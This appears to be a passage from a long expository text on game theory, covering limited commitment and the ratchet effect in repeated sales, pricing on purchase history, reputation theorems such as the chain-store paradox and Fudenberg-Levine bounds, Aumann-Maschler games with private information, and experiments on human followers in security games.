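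That leaves two ways to earn 2.5, both with a first price of 1:

- Both types buy in round 1. The seller learns nothing and charges 3 in round 2, so she earns $1+1.5=2.5$.
- Only the high-value buyer buys in round 1. He pays 1 and then 3, while the low-value buyer pays 0 and then 1, so she earns $(4+1)/2=2.5$.

At a price below 1, both types buy and she earns $p+1.5$, which is less than 2.5. At a price between 1 and 3, the high-value buyer can neither always buy, since he would then rather wait for the price cut, nor always refuse, since the second price would then be 3 and he would rather buy now. He must randomise, and this requires the seller to be willing to randomise after a refusal, so that her belief there is exactly 1/3. If he buys with probability $\gamma$,

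$$\frac{\tfrac12(1-\gamma)}{\tfrac12(1-\gamma)+\tfrac12}=\frac13,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma=\frac12.$$

After a refusal she charges 1 with probability $(3-p)/2$, which makes him indifferent. A purchase happens a quarter of the time and brings her $p+3$. A refusal happens three quarters of the time and brings her 1 in round 2 whichever price she picks. Her total is

$$\tfrac14(p+3)+\tfrac34=1.5+\tfrac{p}{4}.$$

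This is largest at $p=3$, where it is 2.25. A first price of 1 gives her 2.5, so partial revelation is worse for her. Raising the first price from 1 to just 1.01 cuts her total to about 1.75.

The seller loses half a unit by being unable to commit. The high-value buyer gains 2 instead of nothing, and the low-value buyer gets a copy in one round instead of none.

### More rounds, less learning

With three rounds, the high-value buyer would gain 4 by refusing once and then buying twice at a price of 1. To make him reveal his type in round 1, the seller would have to charge −1, that is, pay him to take the item. But the low-value buyer would then also take the money and refuse every later offer, so she cannot separate the two types in the first round. Her best option is to charge 1, learn nothing, and then play the two-round game, for a total of 3.5. Over ten rounds she earns 10.5 in the same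 way, compared with 15 if she could commit.

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) proved the general version for two possible values. When both sides discount by a factor $\delta$ above one half and the game is long, the seller charges the low value until close to the end. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas explain the condition on $\delta$ in their 2005 survey, *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition*. A high-value buyer who reveals himself gains at most the difference between the two values, once. If he is taken for a low-value buyer, he gains this difference in every later round, which is worth $\delta/(1-\delta)$ times as much now. That factor exceeds 1 when $\delta>1/2$, and at $\delta=0.9$ it is 9. Klaus Schmidt extended the result in 1993 to any finite number of values, assuming that strategies depend only on what still matters for payoffs.

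The loss can be even larger when the lowest possible value is zero. If the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, a seller who commits to a price of 1/2 earns an average of 1/4 per round. According to Devanur and colleagues, a seller who cannot commit earns a total that stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call this pattern the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. The name comes from planned economies, where a factory that exceeded its target got a higher one the next year. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner who revises a firm's incentive scheme after seeing its output and cannot commit to how she will revise it. The firm knows its own productivity and produces less than it otherwise would, to avoid a harder schedule later.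 The paper looks for the planner's best linear scheme, which pays a fixed sum plus an amount per unit of output. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* gives the more familiar example of sales bonuses, which firms pay for beating a quota that they usually adjust to past sales.

Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, allowed nonlinear schemes. In their model, a principal employs an agent for two periods under one-period contracts. She sees his cost or profit, which depends on his ability and on effort that she cannot observe, and he can quit after the first period. They found that no first-period scheme makes every type of agent reveal his ability.

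To see why, suppose that ability can be any number in a range and that agents of each ability produced a different output in period 1. An agent could copy the output of someone slightly less able. If his own output was his best choice, producing slightly less barely reduces his period 1 payoff, but the principal then underestimates him and leaves him a profit in period 2. Small lies are therefore profitable, as they were in the previous section. If the principal offered a bonus for the higher output large enough to stop him, the slightly less able agent would produce that output, collect the bonus and quit. In equilibrium, agents of many different abilities therefore produce the same output.

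Much depends on whether the follower can quit. David Baron and David Besanko studied a regulator who cannot commit to later prices but must treat the firm fairly, and a firm that must stay. Under these rules, the firm can reveal its costs in the first period. Edward Lazear argued in 1986 that strong enough incentives can overcome the ratchet effect among workers without any loss of efficiency. In the three-round sale, paying heavily for early revelation is risky because the wrong type may take the payment and leave.

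Pooling can also occur without a ratchet effect. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), the principal can commit to a contract for the whole relationship, but only the agent knows whether and when he has learned something about the project. Even with this commitment, the best contract may treat different types alike. An observer therefore can't conclude that an employer lacks commitment just because able and less able workers produce the same amount.

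A laboratory can separate the two explanations better, because the experimenter decides what each side knows and can promise. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, modelled workers on performance pay whose firms may respond to high output by cutting pay or demanding more. They compared sessions with and without competition in the labour market. Participants held back output substantially when there was no competition, but this effect nearly vanished when there was, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. This agrees with their model, in which a firm cannot cut the pay of a worker who has shown that he is able if a rival would hire him. The result also suggests that the losses in the two-round sale depend on there being one seller. If a second seller with no costs entered in round 2, the price would fall to zero for everyone, and a high-value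 buyer would have no reason to hide his value in round 1.

### Renting, selling and renegotiating

In the examples so far, the buyer effectively rents, paying again each round. Hart and Tirole compared renting with selling a durable good that lasts until the end of the game. Liang's lecture notes on their paper, which share its title, rank the seller's profits when she knows which buyer she is dealing with and would charge the high price in a single-round game. The figures below apply this ranking to the values 1 and 3, three rounds and $\delta=0.9$.

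| | Full commitment | No commitment | Long-term contract, open to renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sale** | 4.07 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| **Rental** | 4.07 | 3.16 | 3.21 |

Without commitment, the seller of the durable good asks 4.71 in round 1. A high-value buyer pays it, and a low-value buyer waits and pays 1.9 in round 2 for the two remaining rounds. A seller who rents charges 1 in round 1, and both types of buyer accept. In round 2 she charges 1.2, which only the high-value buyer accepts, and in round 3 she charges him 3 and the low-value buyer 1. Selling earns more because a buyer who owns the good need not fear a higher price later, so he is willing to reveal his high value at once. The advantage is small here, but it grows with the number of rounds.

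A long-term rental contract gives the buyer the same protection. Hart and Tirole assume that the parties can sign such a contract but cannot promise never to replace it with one that both prefer. With $\delta=0.9$ and a very long horizon, Fudenberg and Villas-Boas's formula implies that a high-value buyer accepts a contract at an average price of $0.1\times3+0.9\times1=1.2$ a round, even if he expects the seller to offer everyone a price of 1 in the next round. With one-round contracts, no price above 1 would get him to reveal his high value.

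Renegotiation keeps the seller from earning the commitment profit of 4.07. Her best contract charges 3 in every round, but once a buyer has refused that price, a lower one leaves both sides at least as well off. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* describes the same problem in insurance. A firm and its insurer agree that the firm will employ too few workers in some circumstances, because this keeps the firm honest about its situation. After the first period the insurer knows the truth, so both gain by dropping the restriction. But if the firm expects this from the start, the restriction no longer keeps it honest, and the parties can share less risk than they would like.

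### Prices based on past purchases

Online shops can recognise returning customers and charge them different prices. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas analyse this in a two-period model with many buyers. Suppose that their values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that nobody discounts. A seller who cannot recognise customers charges 0.5 in both periods and earns 0.5 per buyer in total. If she can recognise them, she charges 0.3 in the first period, and buyers with values above 0.6 accept. In the second period she charges these customers 0.6 and everyone else 0.3, and her total earnings fall to 0.45 per buyer. A buyer with value 0.5 would gain 0.2 by buying in the first period, but he would then face a price of 0.6 in the second. He can gain the same 0.2 by waiting, so he waits.

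She loses only because the buyers look ahead. If they thought only about the current price, she would charge 0.57 in the first period, then 0.57 to returning customers and 0.29 to the others, and earn 0.57. Recognizing past customers therefore helps her if buyers are myopic but hurts her if they are forward-looking, so the value of purchase records depends on how real customers behave, which a later section discusses.

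Miguel Villas-Boas models a market where new buyers keep arriving and each stays for two periods. The seller can recognise past customers but cannot tell a newcomer from someone who held out. Her price for unfamiliar customers then alternates. With uniform values and $\delta=0.4$, it is 0.47 in one period, which leaves some buyers waiting, and 0.38 in the next, which attracts them. She again earns less than if she recognised nobody. If she could also tell customers' ages, she would earn even less, because she would offer those who held out a lower price and more buyers would hold out.

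In *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, Acquisti and Varian (2001) began with a monopoly seller who can commit and rational buyers whose values never change. The seller can set prices that separate high-value from low-value buyers, but she never gains from doing so, as the no-learning theorem also implies. They then relaxed the assumptions one at a time, letting the seller offer better service to returning customers, removing her ability to commit, and introducing competition. In each case there are equilibria in which prices depend on past purchases.

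Keeping purchase records is most favourable to the seller when it improves service, because the records then create value. Suppose that in the two-round sale the shop keeps a returning customer's details, which makes his second purchase worth 0.5 more to him. A seller who can commit then charges 3 in round 1, and in round 2 she charges 3.5 after a purchase and 3 after a refusal. The high-value buyer has no reason to hide his valuation.

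### What can stand in for commitment

A seller who does not know who bought before cannot use buyers' past purchases against them. According to Liang's notes, a seller who rents to anonymous buyers earns the full commitment profit even if she cannot make any promises. In the two-round sale with many buyers and no purchase records, she charges 3 in both rounds, and each buyer is too small a part of the market to lower the next price by refusing. A law against prices based on purchase history would have the same effect, raising her revenue from 2.5 to 3 per buyer and removing the gain of 2 that a high-value buyer makes by being hard to identify. The law can therefore harm buyers who think ahead, although it may protect those who don't.

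Another substitute is a promise never to raise the price for someone who has bought, as in phone contracts that fix the rate for a year or two. Devanur and colleagues point out that sellers often make this promise but rarely promise not to cut prices, which would be harder to enforce because buyer and seller both gain from a cut when the price is above the buyer's value. With uniform values, a seller who promises not to raise the price earns about $\sqrt{n/2}$ over $n$ rounds. She earns about 7 over 100 rounds, far above the fixed limit on her earnings without any promise but well below the 25 she would earn with full commitment.

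The seller can earn more if something also slows her price cuts. Devanur and colleagues consider a game that may end after any round, in which the seller must always charge the same fraction of the highest value she still thinks possible. When the game is likely to be long, her best fraction is about 0.586, and she earns about 69% of the commitment revenue. If the chance of ending is 1% a round, each refusal lowers her price by only about 0.7%, so a high-value buyer gains little by waiting. A published pricing formula could slow her price cuts in this way if she could not change it, though she would want to after the first refusal.

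Contracts can also hide information from a leader who would misuse it. A leader who can commit can ask the follower for his type (see the equilibrium section). Without commitment this fails, because he expects her to use an honest answer against him. In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2021), the buyer reports to an automated contract that does not pass the report on to the seller. She can scrap the contract at any time, but she then loses the information it holds.

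Their setting is the sale of a single durable good, for which the Coase conjecture, named after the economist Ronald Coase, predicts that a very patient seller who can only post prices will earn little more than the lowest value. Suppose that the good is worth 1 or 3 in total, with equal probability. The following contract does better:

1. The buyer reports his value. If he reports 3, he gets the good at once with probability 0.8, at a price of 1.125. If he reports 1, he gets nothing yet.
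2. In every later period, the good is sold with a small fixed probability, at a price equal to the reported value. The probability is set so that the sale, after discounting for delay, is worth three quarters of an immediate one.

If no sale happens at the start, the seller's probability that the buyer's value is 3 falls to 1/6. The rest of the contract is then worth $0.75\times(\tfrac16\times3+\tfrac56\times1)=1$ to her. She would get the same by scrapping it and selling at 1, so she has no reason to scrap it. The high-value buyer gains $0.8\times1.875=1.5$ by being honest, and as much by reporting a value of 1 and waiting. The seller earns 1.05 on average, slightly more than 1 but far less than the 1.5 she would earn with commitment. Brzustowski and colleagues proved that such a gain remains possible however patient the players are. They also note that Laura Doval and Vasiliki Skreta reached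 the opposite answer for one-period contracts with public signals, where the seller can do no better than post a price in each period.

Some leaders lose nothing by being unable to commit to future offers. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) models a broker who sells data to a producer of unknown type. If she can offer a full menu of contracts within one period, she earns the commitment payoff immediately. The menu she would choose under commitment already serves every type, so no one is left for her to offer a lower price later. In the two-round sale, by contrast, the best policy under commitment leaves the low-value buyer without the item, which tempts the seller to cut the price. The broker loses bargaining power only when she is limited to simple contracts.

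The follower has to be able to see whatever binds the leader. In *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026), a principal knows how far she can bind herself, but the agent does not. The outcome is the same as if she had the least commitment power the agent thinks possible, even when she has much more. This favours public forms of commitment, such as signed contracts, published rules and laws, over private resolve. The result concerns a contracting problem in which the agent does not learn about the principal over many rounds. Related models of long relationships give the opposite result, and in them a leader may be able to build a reputation for keeping her word.

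## When the leader's own type is in doubt

Followers may trust a leader's word even without a binding contract if they think she might be a committed type, who plays the same strategy in every round whatever happens. In the games so far, the leader was unsure of the followers' payoffs. Here she knows them, but the followers do not know whether she is committed or an ordinary player, who maximises her payoff. She can gain from this doubt even when it is very small.

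### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town, one potential competitor decides whether to enter the market, after seeing what happened in the earlier towns. If he stays out, the chain's owner gets 5 and he gets 1. If he enters, she can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

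In the last town a price war can't frighten anyone else, so the owner shares the market and the last competitor enters. The 19th competitor knows that she will share in town 20 whatever happens in his own town. A war with him would gain her nothing, so he enters. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so all 20 enter and she earns 40. Selten called this a paradox because few people would expect it. An owner who kept out the first 17 competitors by threatening war would earn 91, even if she shared with the last three.

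David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts resolved the paradox in 1982 by adding a small chance that the owner is a type who always fights. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that, however small this chance is, competitors stay out until the last few towns, and the number of those towns does not depend on the total.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the owner is committed to a price war against every entrant. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out if he expects a war with probability above one half. An owner who shares even once reveals that she is ordinary, and every later competitor enters. An ordinary owner would share with the last competitor, so he stays out only if he believes the probability that she is committed is above one half.

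With two towns left and the belief that the owner is committed to fighting below one half, an ordinary owner randomises over whether to fight entry. If she never fought, a war would prove she was committed and keep the last competitor out, so she would want to fight. If she always fought, a war would leave the last competitor's belief unchanged and he would enter anyway, so fighting would gain her nothing. She fights just often enough that the belief after a war is one half, which makes the total chance of war after entry twice the current belief. The competitor in the second-to-last town therefore stays out if his belief is above one quarter, because the chance of war is then above one half.

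Each additional remaining town halves the belief needed to keep a competitor out. That belief is 1/64 with six towns left and falls below 1%, to 1/128, with seven left. The first 14 competitors therefore stay out and the 15th enters. The ordinary owner expects $14\times5+6\times2=82$, about twice the 40 she would earn if everyone knew her type. With 1,000 towns, the first 994 competitors would stay out.

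The answer depends on which committed type the competitors think the owner might be. A 1% chance that the owner always shares would change nothing. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that, in long games between the same players, the right committed type can support almost any payoffs above those of a one-round equilibrium.

### The reputation theorem

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoided this difficulty by looking for a payoff that the leader is guaranteed in every Nash equilibrium, rather than solving for the equilibrium itself. Followers may consider any number of committed types possible, provided that one of them always plays the Stackelberg action, here meaning the single action the leader would most like to commit to.

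Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate the problem with a firm that sells to a new customer in each round. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a custom-made or standard product without first seeing that effort. Later customers do see it.

| | Custom | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

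This is the first two-by-two game with low effort as row 1 and each of the leader's payoffs one unit lower. In a single round, the seller therefore gets 1 without commitment and 2 if she can commit to high effort. In the infinitely repeated game, a patient seller known to be ordinary can earn any average payoff from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium. Even if she has always worked hard, the theory does not imply that customers will expect high effort next time.

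Now let $\mu^*$ be the prior probability of a type who always plays the Stackelberg action $a^*$. Let $u^*$ be the Stackelberg payoff, $u_{\min}$ the lowest payoff the leader can get while playing $a^*$, and $\delta$ her discount factor. The theorem guarantees that in every Nash equilibrium the ordinary leader's average payoff, with later rounds discounted, is at least

$$\delta^{\kappa}u^*+(1-\delta^{\kappa})\,u_{\min},$$

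where $\kappa$ is a whole number that depends on $\mu^*$ but not on $\delta$. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the bound approaches $u^*$.

The proof, which Manea (2016) sets out in *Reputation*, starts by asking what happens if the leader plays $a^*$ in every round. Let $b_t$ be the followers' belief in the committed type before round $t$, and let $\pi_t$ be the probability they give to seeing $a^*$ in that round, counting all her possible types. The committed type plays $a^*$ for certain, so once they have seen it, Bayes' rule gives

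$$b_{t+1}=\frac{b_t}{\pi_t}.$$

The belief never falls, because $\pi_t$ is at most 1. In any round where followers gave $a^*$ a probability of $q$ or less, it rises by a factor of at least $1/q$. After $n$ such surprises it is at least $\mu^*/q^n$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so

$$n\le\frac{\ln\mu^*}{\ln q}.$$

The limit on surprises gives a lower bound on the leader's payoff. Each follower has finitely many actions, so there is some $q<1$ such that a follower who expects $a^*$ with probability above $q$ plays a best response to $a^*$. If the leader always plays $a^*$, followers can therefore fail to play a best response to it in at most $\kappa$ rounds, where $\kappa$ is the limit on $n$ rounded down. In the worst case these rounds come first and she gets $u_{\min}$ in each, which gives the formula above. The ordinary leader could always play $a^*$, and in a Nash equilibrium she cannot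 gain by changing her strategy, so her equilibrium payoff must be at least this high.

In the seller's game, customers buy the custom product if they expect high effort with probability above one half, so $q=0.5$ and each surprise at least doubles the belief. Six doublings take it from 0.01 to 0.64, and a seventh would take it above 1, so there are at most six rounds in which a customer does not expect high effort. The seller gets at least 0 in those rounds and 2 in the others. With $\delta=0.99$, her payoff is at least $0.99^6 \times 2 \approx 1.88$, about 94% of the Stackelberg payoff of 2.

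| Prior on the committed type | Most rounds lost | Share kept, $\delta=0.9$ | Share kept, $\delta=0.99$ | Share kept, $\delta=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 25% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 14% | 83% | 98% |

A share below 50% is no use to this seller, because she can get 1 in every round by making low effort. The guarantee therefore requires patience much more than a large prior. It also depends on how cautious the customers are. If they bought the custom product only when they expected high effort with probability above 0.9, she could lose up to 43 rounds, and the guaranteed share at $\delta=0.99$ would be 65%. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) emphasizes that the argument requires a leader who expects, with high probability, to play very many rounds. If the relationship is likely to end while high effort still surprises customers,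 she may never recover what she gave up to build her reputation.

Customers need not become convinced that the seller is committed. If they expect an ordinary seller to work hard too, high effort doesn't surprise them and their belief may stay at 1% forever, but they still buy the custom product.

### How often the leader keeps to the Stackelberg action

The theorem bounds the leader's payoff but does not imply that she plays the Stackelberg action in most rounds. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium behaviors in repeated games*, studied how rarely a very patient leader can play it in equilibrium, with rounds discounted at the same rate as her payoffs. In the seller's game, she can play it as little as one third of the time.

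The calculation uses two kinds of round. In the first, the seller makes high effort with probability one half, which is just enough for customers to buy the custom product, and she averages 2.5. In the second, she makes low effort, customers buy the standard product, and she gets 1. Her overall average must be at least 2, because she could always get about that much by imitating the committed type. So at least two thirds of the rounds must be of the first kind, which means she makes high effort in at least one third of all rounds. Li and Pei proved that an equilibrium with this minimum frequency exists, and also equilibria with any higher frequency, up to high effort in every round.

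Customers' payoffs average 3 in the equilibrium where the seller always works hard, but only about 1.33 in the one with the least effort. A reputation that is good for the seller may therefore do little for her customers.

Li and Pei also draw conclusions for policy. If a tax on the custom product made customers buy it only when they expected high effort with probability at least 0.8, the lowest possible frequency of high effort would rise from one third to two thirds. For a chain store, a small subsidy to competitors who enter makes the owner fight more often in the worst equilibrium. If the subsidy is large enough that competitors enter even when sure of a price war, she stops fighting altogether.

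The information customers can look up also matters. Some rating sites show only how many good and bad ratings a seller has received recently. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) studies customers who see how often the seller chose each effort level in her last $K$ rounds, but not in what order. Pei assumes that effort lowers her payoff less when customers trust her. Under this assumption, her payoff guarantee holds even if $K=1$, and when $K$ is small enough, she works hard in almost every round of every equilibrium.

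A longer record can make the seller's behaviour worse. Suppose customers see the last $K=10$ rounds and expect an ordinary seller to shirk once every ten. A customer who sees one lapse knows she is not the committed type. But he doesn't know when it happened, so he puts the chance of another lapse today at only about a tenth, and he still trusts her. She therefore loses nothing by shirking once every ten rounds. With a shorter record, the same lapse would make him expect shirking often enough to stop trusting her.

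A leader's reputation also depends on a reliable record of its past actions. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) studies a patient firm that can erase its own action from the record for less than the cost of supplying high quality. Building a reputation then takes so long that the firm gains nothing from it, even if only a small fraction of firms can supply low quality and erase records.

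### Noisy observation and fading reputations

Customers often see reviews rather than the seller's effort. Suppose that high effort brings a good review with probability 0.8 and low effort with probability 0.2. If customers believe with probability 0.01 that the seller is committed and expect an ordinary seller to shirk, a good review raises this belief to about 0.039 and a bad one lowers it to about 0.0025. A seller who works hard gets four good reviews for every bad one on average, so the belief usually rises but sometimes falls.

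Levine and Fudenberg extended their theorem to this case in 1992. If the leader always plays the committed type's strategy, then with high probability followers' forecasts of the signals are far wrong in only a limited number of rounds. In the other rounds they respond almost as if they knew her strategy. The extension also covers types committed to a mixed strategy, because each action the leader draws is a noisy signal of the probabilities. A patient seller can secure a payoff of nearly 2.5 if customers think she may be committed to choosing high effort with probability slightly above one half.

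When reviews are noisy, a little doubt about the seller's type can earn her more than any equilibrium without it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) analyse the same payoffs in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. By their formula, a patient seller whom everyone knows to be ordinary can average at most 1.67 with the review probabilities above, because customers have to react to bad reviews to keep her working, and even a hard-working seller gets some. If there is any chance that she is committed to high effort, a sufficiently patient seller gets close to 2 in every equilibrium.

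But Cripps and colleagues proved that this benefit does not last. They assume that every signal is possible after every action, that followers can tell the leader's actions apart given enough signals, and that the committed strategy is not part of a one-round equilibrium. Under these conditions, followers almost surely learn eventually that an ordinary leader is ordinary.

Suppose instead that the customers' belief settled at some level in between. They would have stopped learning from the reviews, which is possible only if they expected the ordinary seller to work as hard as the committed one. But one more bad review would hardly change their minds, so the ordinary seller could shirk with little harm to her reputation, and she would. Over time, many such lapses would reveal that she is ordinary. When customers see effort directly, she can keep her reputation forever, because a single lapse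 exposes her at once and they can punish it.

The two theorems are consistent because they concern different parts of the game. Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee applies to the leader's discounted average payoff from the first round on, and with $\delta=0.99$ the rounds after round 500 carry less than 1% of the weight in that average. Those later rounds matter more to someone who studies a market that has been running for decades, or who cares about all customers equally.

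Many real reputations do last, and *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) lists several explanations that economists have offered:

- **The leader's type may change.** A firm may get a new owner, for example. Wolitzky reports a result of Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson for a leader whose type chance draws afresh with probability $\rho$ in each round. At any point in an equilibrium, she has the same guarantee as a new leader whose prior is $\rho$ times the original. With $\rho=0.01$ and a prior of 0.01, this is a prior of 0.0001, for which the seller's guarantee is still 88% at $\delta=0.99$ if customers see her effort.
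- **Followers may forget.** In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, followers see only the last $K$ rounds. After the leader exploits them, their trust recovers step by step, and once her visible record is clean she exploits them again, so the cycle never ends.
- **Leaders may compete.** Customers who can go elsewhere give each firm a reason to keep its good name.

### Responses that followers never see

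Levine and Fudenberg's theorem assumes the two sides move at the same time. They warn that it needs modifying when the follower moves first, because the follower may then be unable to tell some of the leader's strategies apart.

Suppose a customer first decides whether to buy, and the seller chooses the quality only if he does. Buying gives him 1 if the quality is high and −1 if it is low, and not buying gives him 0. If customers think the seller is committed to high quality with probability 0.01 and expect an ordinary seller to deliver low quality, nobody buys. Nobody then sees any quality, so the belief stays at 0.01 forever. This is a Nash equilibrium in which even a very patient seller earns nothing, because she never gets a chance to show customers high quality. The chain-store owner does not have this problem. Competitors who stay out learn nothing about her, but she wants them to stay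 out, and any competitor who enters gives her a chance to fight.

### Followers who are also patient

A follower who expects to meet the leader again has to consider both her current action and how she will respond later to his choice. Suppose that the seller has a single regular customer, who has always bought the standard product and seen high effort. He doesn't know what she would do if he switched to the custom product, and he may suspect that she would shirk from then on. He may then never switch, however long she works hard, so the theorem can fail even if she is far more patient than he is.

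The suspicion does not matter when the leader's preferred action already holds the follower to the lowest payoff she can force on him, because she cannot punish him more harshly. Klaus Schmidt proved in 1993 that her guarantee still holds in such games.

Noise can also restore the leader's reputation advantage against a long-lived follower. In *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) assume that each player sees only an imperfect signal of the other's actions, and that any signal possible after one of the follower's actions is possible after all of them. Every response in the leader's strategy is then used occasionally, so the follower learns the whole strategy, including its rewards and punishments. If the follower is patient and the leader is much more patient, she gets nearly the highest average payoff that still leaves him at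 least what he could secure for himself.

This can be far more than the one-round Stackelberg payoff. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. The leader's best one-round commitment is to defect, which earns her 0. In the repeated game, she can alternate between cooperating and defecting while the follower always cooperates, provided he expects to do worse whenever he stops. If each action goes wrong with probability 0.05, she averages 1.4 and he averages 0.05, which is all he could get on his own. With less noise, she has to be more patient for this result to hold, so it matters most when the noise is considerable.

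If both players are equally patient and either may be committed, reputation can fail even when they want the same thing. Wolitzky describes a game in which each player gets 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each may be a type who always plays B. Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas showed in 1997 that if such types are rare and both players are patient, there are equilibria in which both get payoffs close to 0. The time one player is willing to spend convincing the other grows in proportion to how much convincing the other needs.

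### How much of a secret to use

In all these games the followers know their own payoffs and need only guess what the leader will do. In the 1960s Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied a repeated zero-sum game in which chance draws one of several payoff tables and only the leader learns which. The players use this table in every round and see each other's actions, but the follower does not see his payoffs. Both care about their average payoff over a very long time. There is no committed type. If the leader acts on what she knows, her actions reveal it to the follower.

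Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, works through an example in which the leader does best by using only part of its private information. Tables A and B are equally likely, and their entries are the leader's payoffs.

| | A, left | A, middle | A, right | B, left | B, middle | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Row 2** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

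If the leader plays row 1 in A and row 2 in B, the follower soon works out which table they are in. He then plays middle in A and left in B, and she gets 0. If she ignores what she knows, he plays right, where her payoffs in the two tables average to 0.

She does better by choosing a row at random once and playing it in every round. In A she picks row 1 with probability 3/4, and in B with probability 1/4. A follower who sees row 1 concludes that the table is A with probability 3/4. He then loses an average of $\tfrac34\times4=3$ a round if he plays left, $\tfrac14\times4=1$ if he plays middle, and $\tfrac34\times2-\tfrac14\times2=1$ if he plays right. Row 2 is the mirror image, so she averages at least 1 a round whatever he does.

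The general result uses the concave envelope, which also gave the program HUNTER its upper bounds. Let $p$ be the follower's probability for A, and let $u(p)$ be what the leader can guarantee in one round if she ignores her information, so that only the average of the two tables matters. In the example,

$$u(p)=\min\{4p,\ 4(1-p),\ |4p-2|\},$$

which is 0 at $p=0$, $1/2$ and $1$, and reaches its highest value of 1 at $p=1/4$ and $p=3/4$. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the long game is the concave envelope of $u$ at the prior. At $p=1/2$ the envelope is 1, halfway along the line that joins the two peaks.

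The leader can reach the envelope because randomising as above lets her split the follower's belief into any set of new beliefs whose average is the prior. She then ignores the rest of her information. In the example, she moves the belief to 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability and earns 1 in either case.

The leader cannot do better, because she cannot keep changing the follower's belief. His belief before each round is the average of what it may be afterward, which limits how much it can change in total. With two equally likely payoff tables, the changes in the two probabilities add up to at most $1/\sqrt T$ a round on average over $T$ rounds, or 0.01 over 10,000 rounds. She therefore reveals almost nothing in nearly all rounds. In those rounds, a follower who plays his best strategy for the average table at his current belief holds her payoff close to $u$ at that belief.

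In other games the leader should use either all of her information or none of it. Suppose she gets 1 in table A if the play is row 1 and left, 1 in table B if it is row 2 and right, and 0 otherwise. If the tables are equally likely, playing the right row for each table earns her 1/2 on average in the first round and then nothing, because the follower now knows which column to avoid. If she picks her row by tossing a fair coin in every round, whatever the table, she earns 1/4 per round on average. Here $u(p)=p(1-p)$ is concave, so she should reveal nothing. If $u$ is convex instead, its concave envelope is a straight line between the two ends, and she loses nothing by revealing everything.

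According to *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022), these results still hold when a new follower plays each round, provided each one sees all past actions. The change does matter if followers must give up some payoff to see them. Suppose that in the last game the follower cannot see the leader's row unless he inspects it, and that inspecting lowers his payoff by 2 whichever table applies. A follower who stays for the whole game will inspect occasionally, which holds the leader to 1/4. A follower who plays only one round never inspects, because only his successors would benefit. The leader can then play the right row for each table in every round without revealing the table, and she earns 1/2.

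## How people play the follower in experiments

A leader who announces a commitment or builds a reputation for one gains only if followers respond as the theory predicts. That prediction can be fragile. In the first two-by-two game, the half-half mix leaves the follower indifferent, and the leader earns 3.5 only if he then goes right. Researchers have tested how people play the follower, mostly in security games.

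Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, used an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure", with three guards and eight gates, one for each terminal at Los Angeles airport, where ARMOR scheduled the patrols. For every gate, the player sees the reward for opening it unguarded, the penalty for meeting a guard, and the probability that a guard is there. One gate has a reward of 8, a penalty of −3 and a guard with probability 0.59, so opening it earns $0.41\times8-0.59\times3=1.51$ on average. A best-responding player opens the gate with the highest average payoff. In most of these studies, the players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and they earned more if they chose well.

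### Followers who make mistakes

People often open a different gate. The usual model of such mistakes is quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995. A follower of type $k$ plays $j$ with probability

$$q_k(j\mid x)=\frac{e^{\lambda u^F_k(x,j)}}{\sum_{j'}e^{\lambda u^F_k(x,j')}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly payoffs affect the follower's choice. At $\lambda=0$ he picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows he comes close to a best response. The more a mistake lowers his payoff, the less often he makes it.

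The leader's best commitment changes against such a follower. In the first two-by-two game, if she plays row 1 with probability $p$, he goes right with probability $r=1/(1+e^{\lambda(2p-1)})$ and her expected payoff is $1+p+2r$. At $p=1/2$ he goes right only half the time, whatever $\lambda$ is, so her expected payoff is 2.5.

| $\lambda$ | Best probability of row 1 | Her payoff | Her payoff from half-half |
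|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.77 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.27 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 3.44 | 2.5 |
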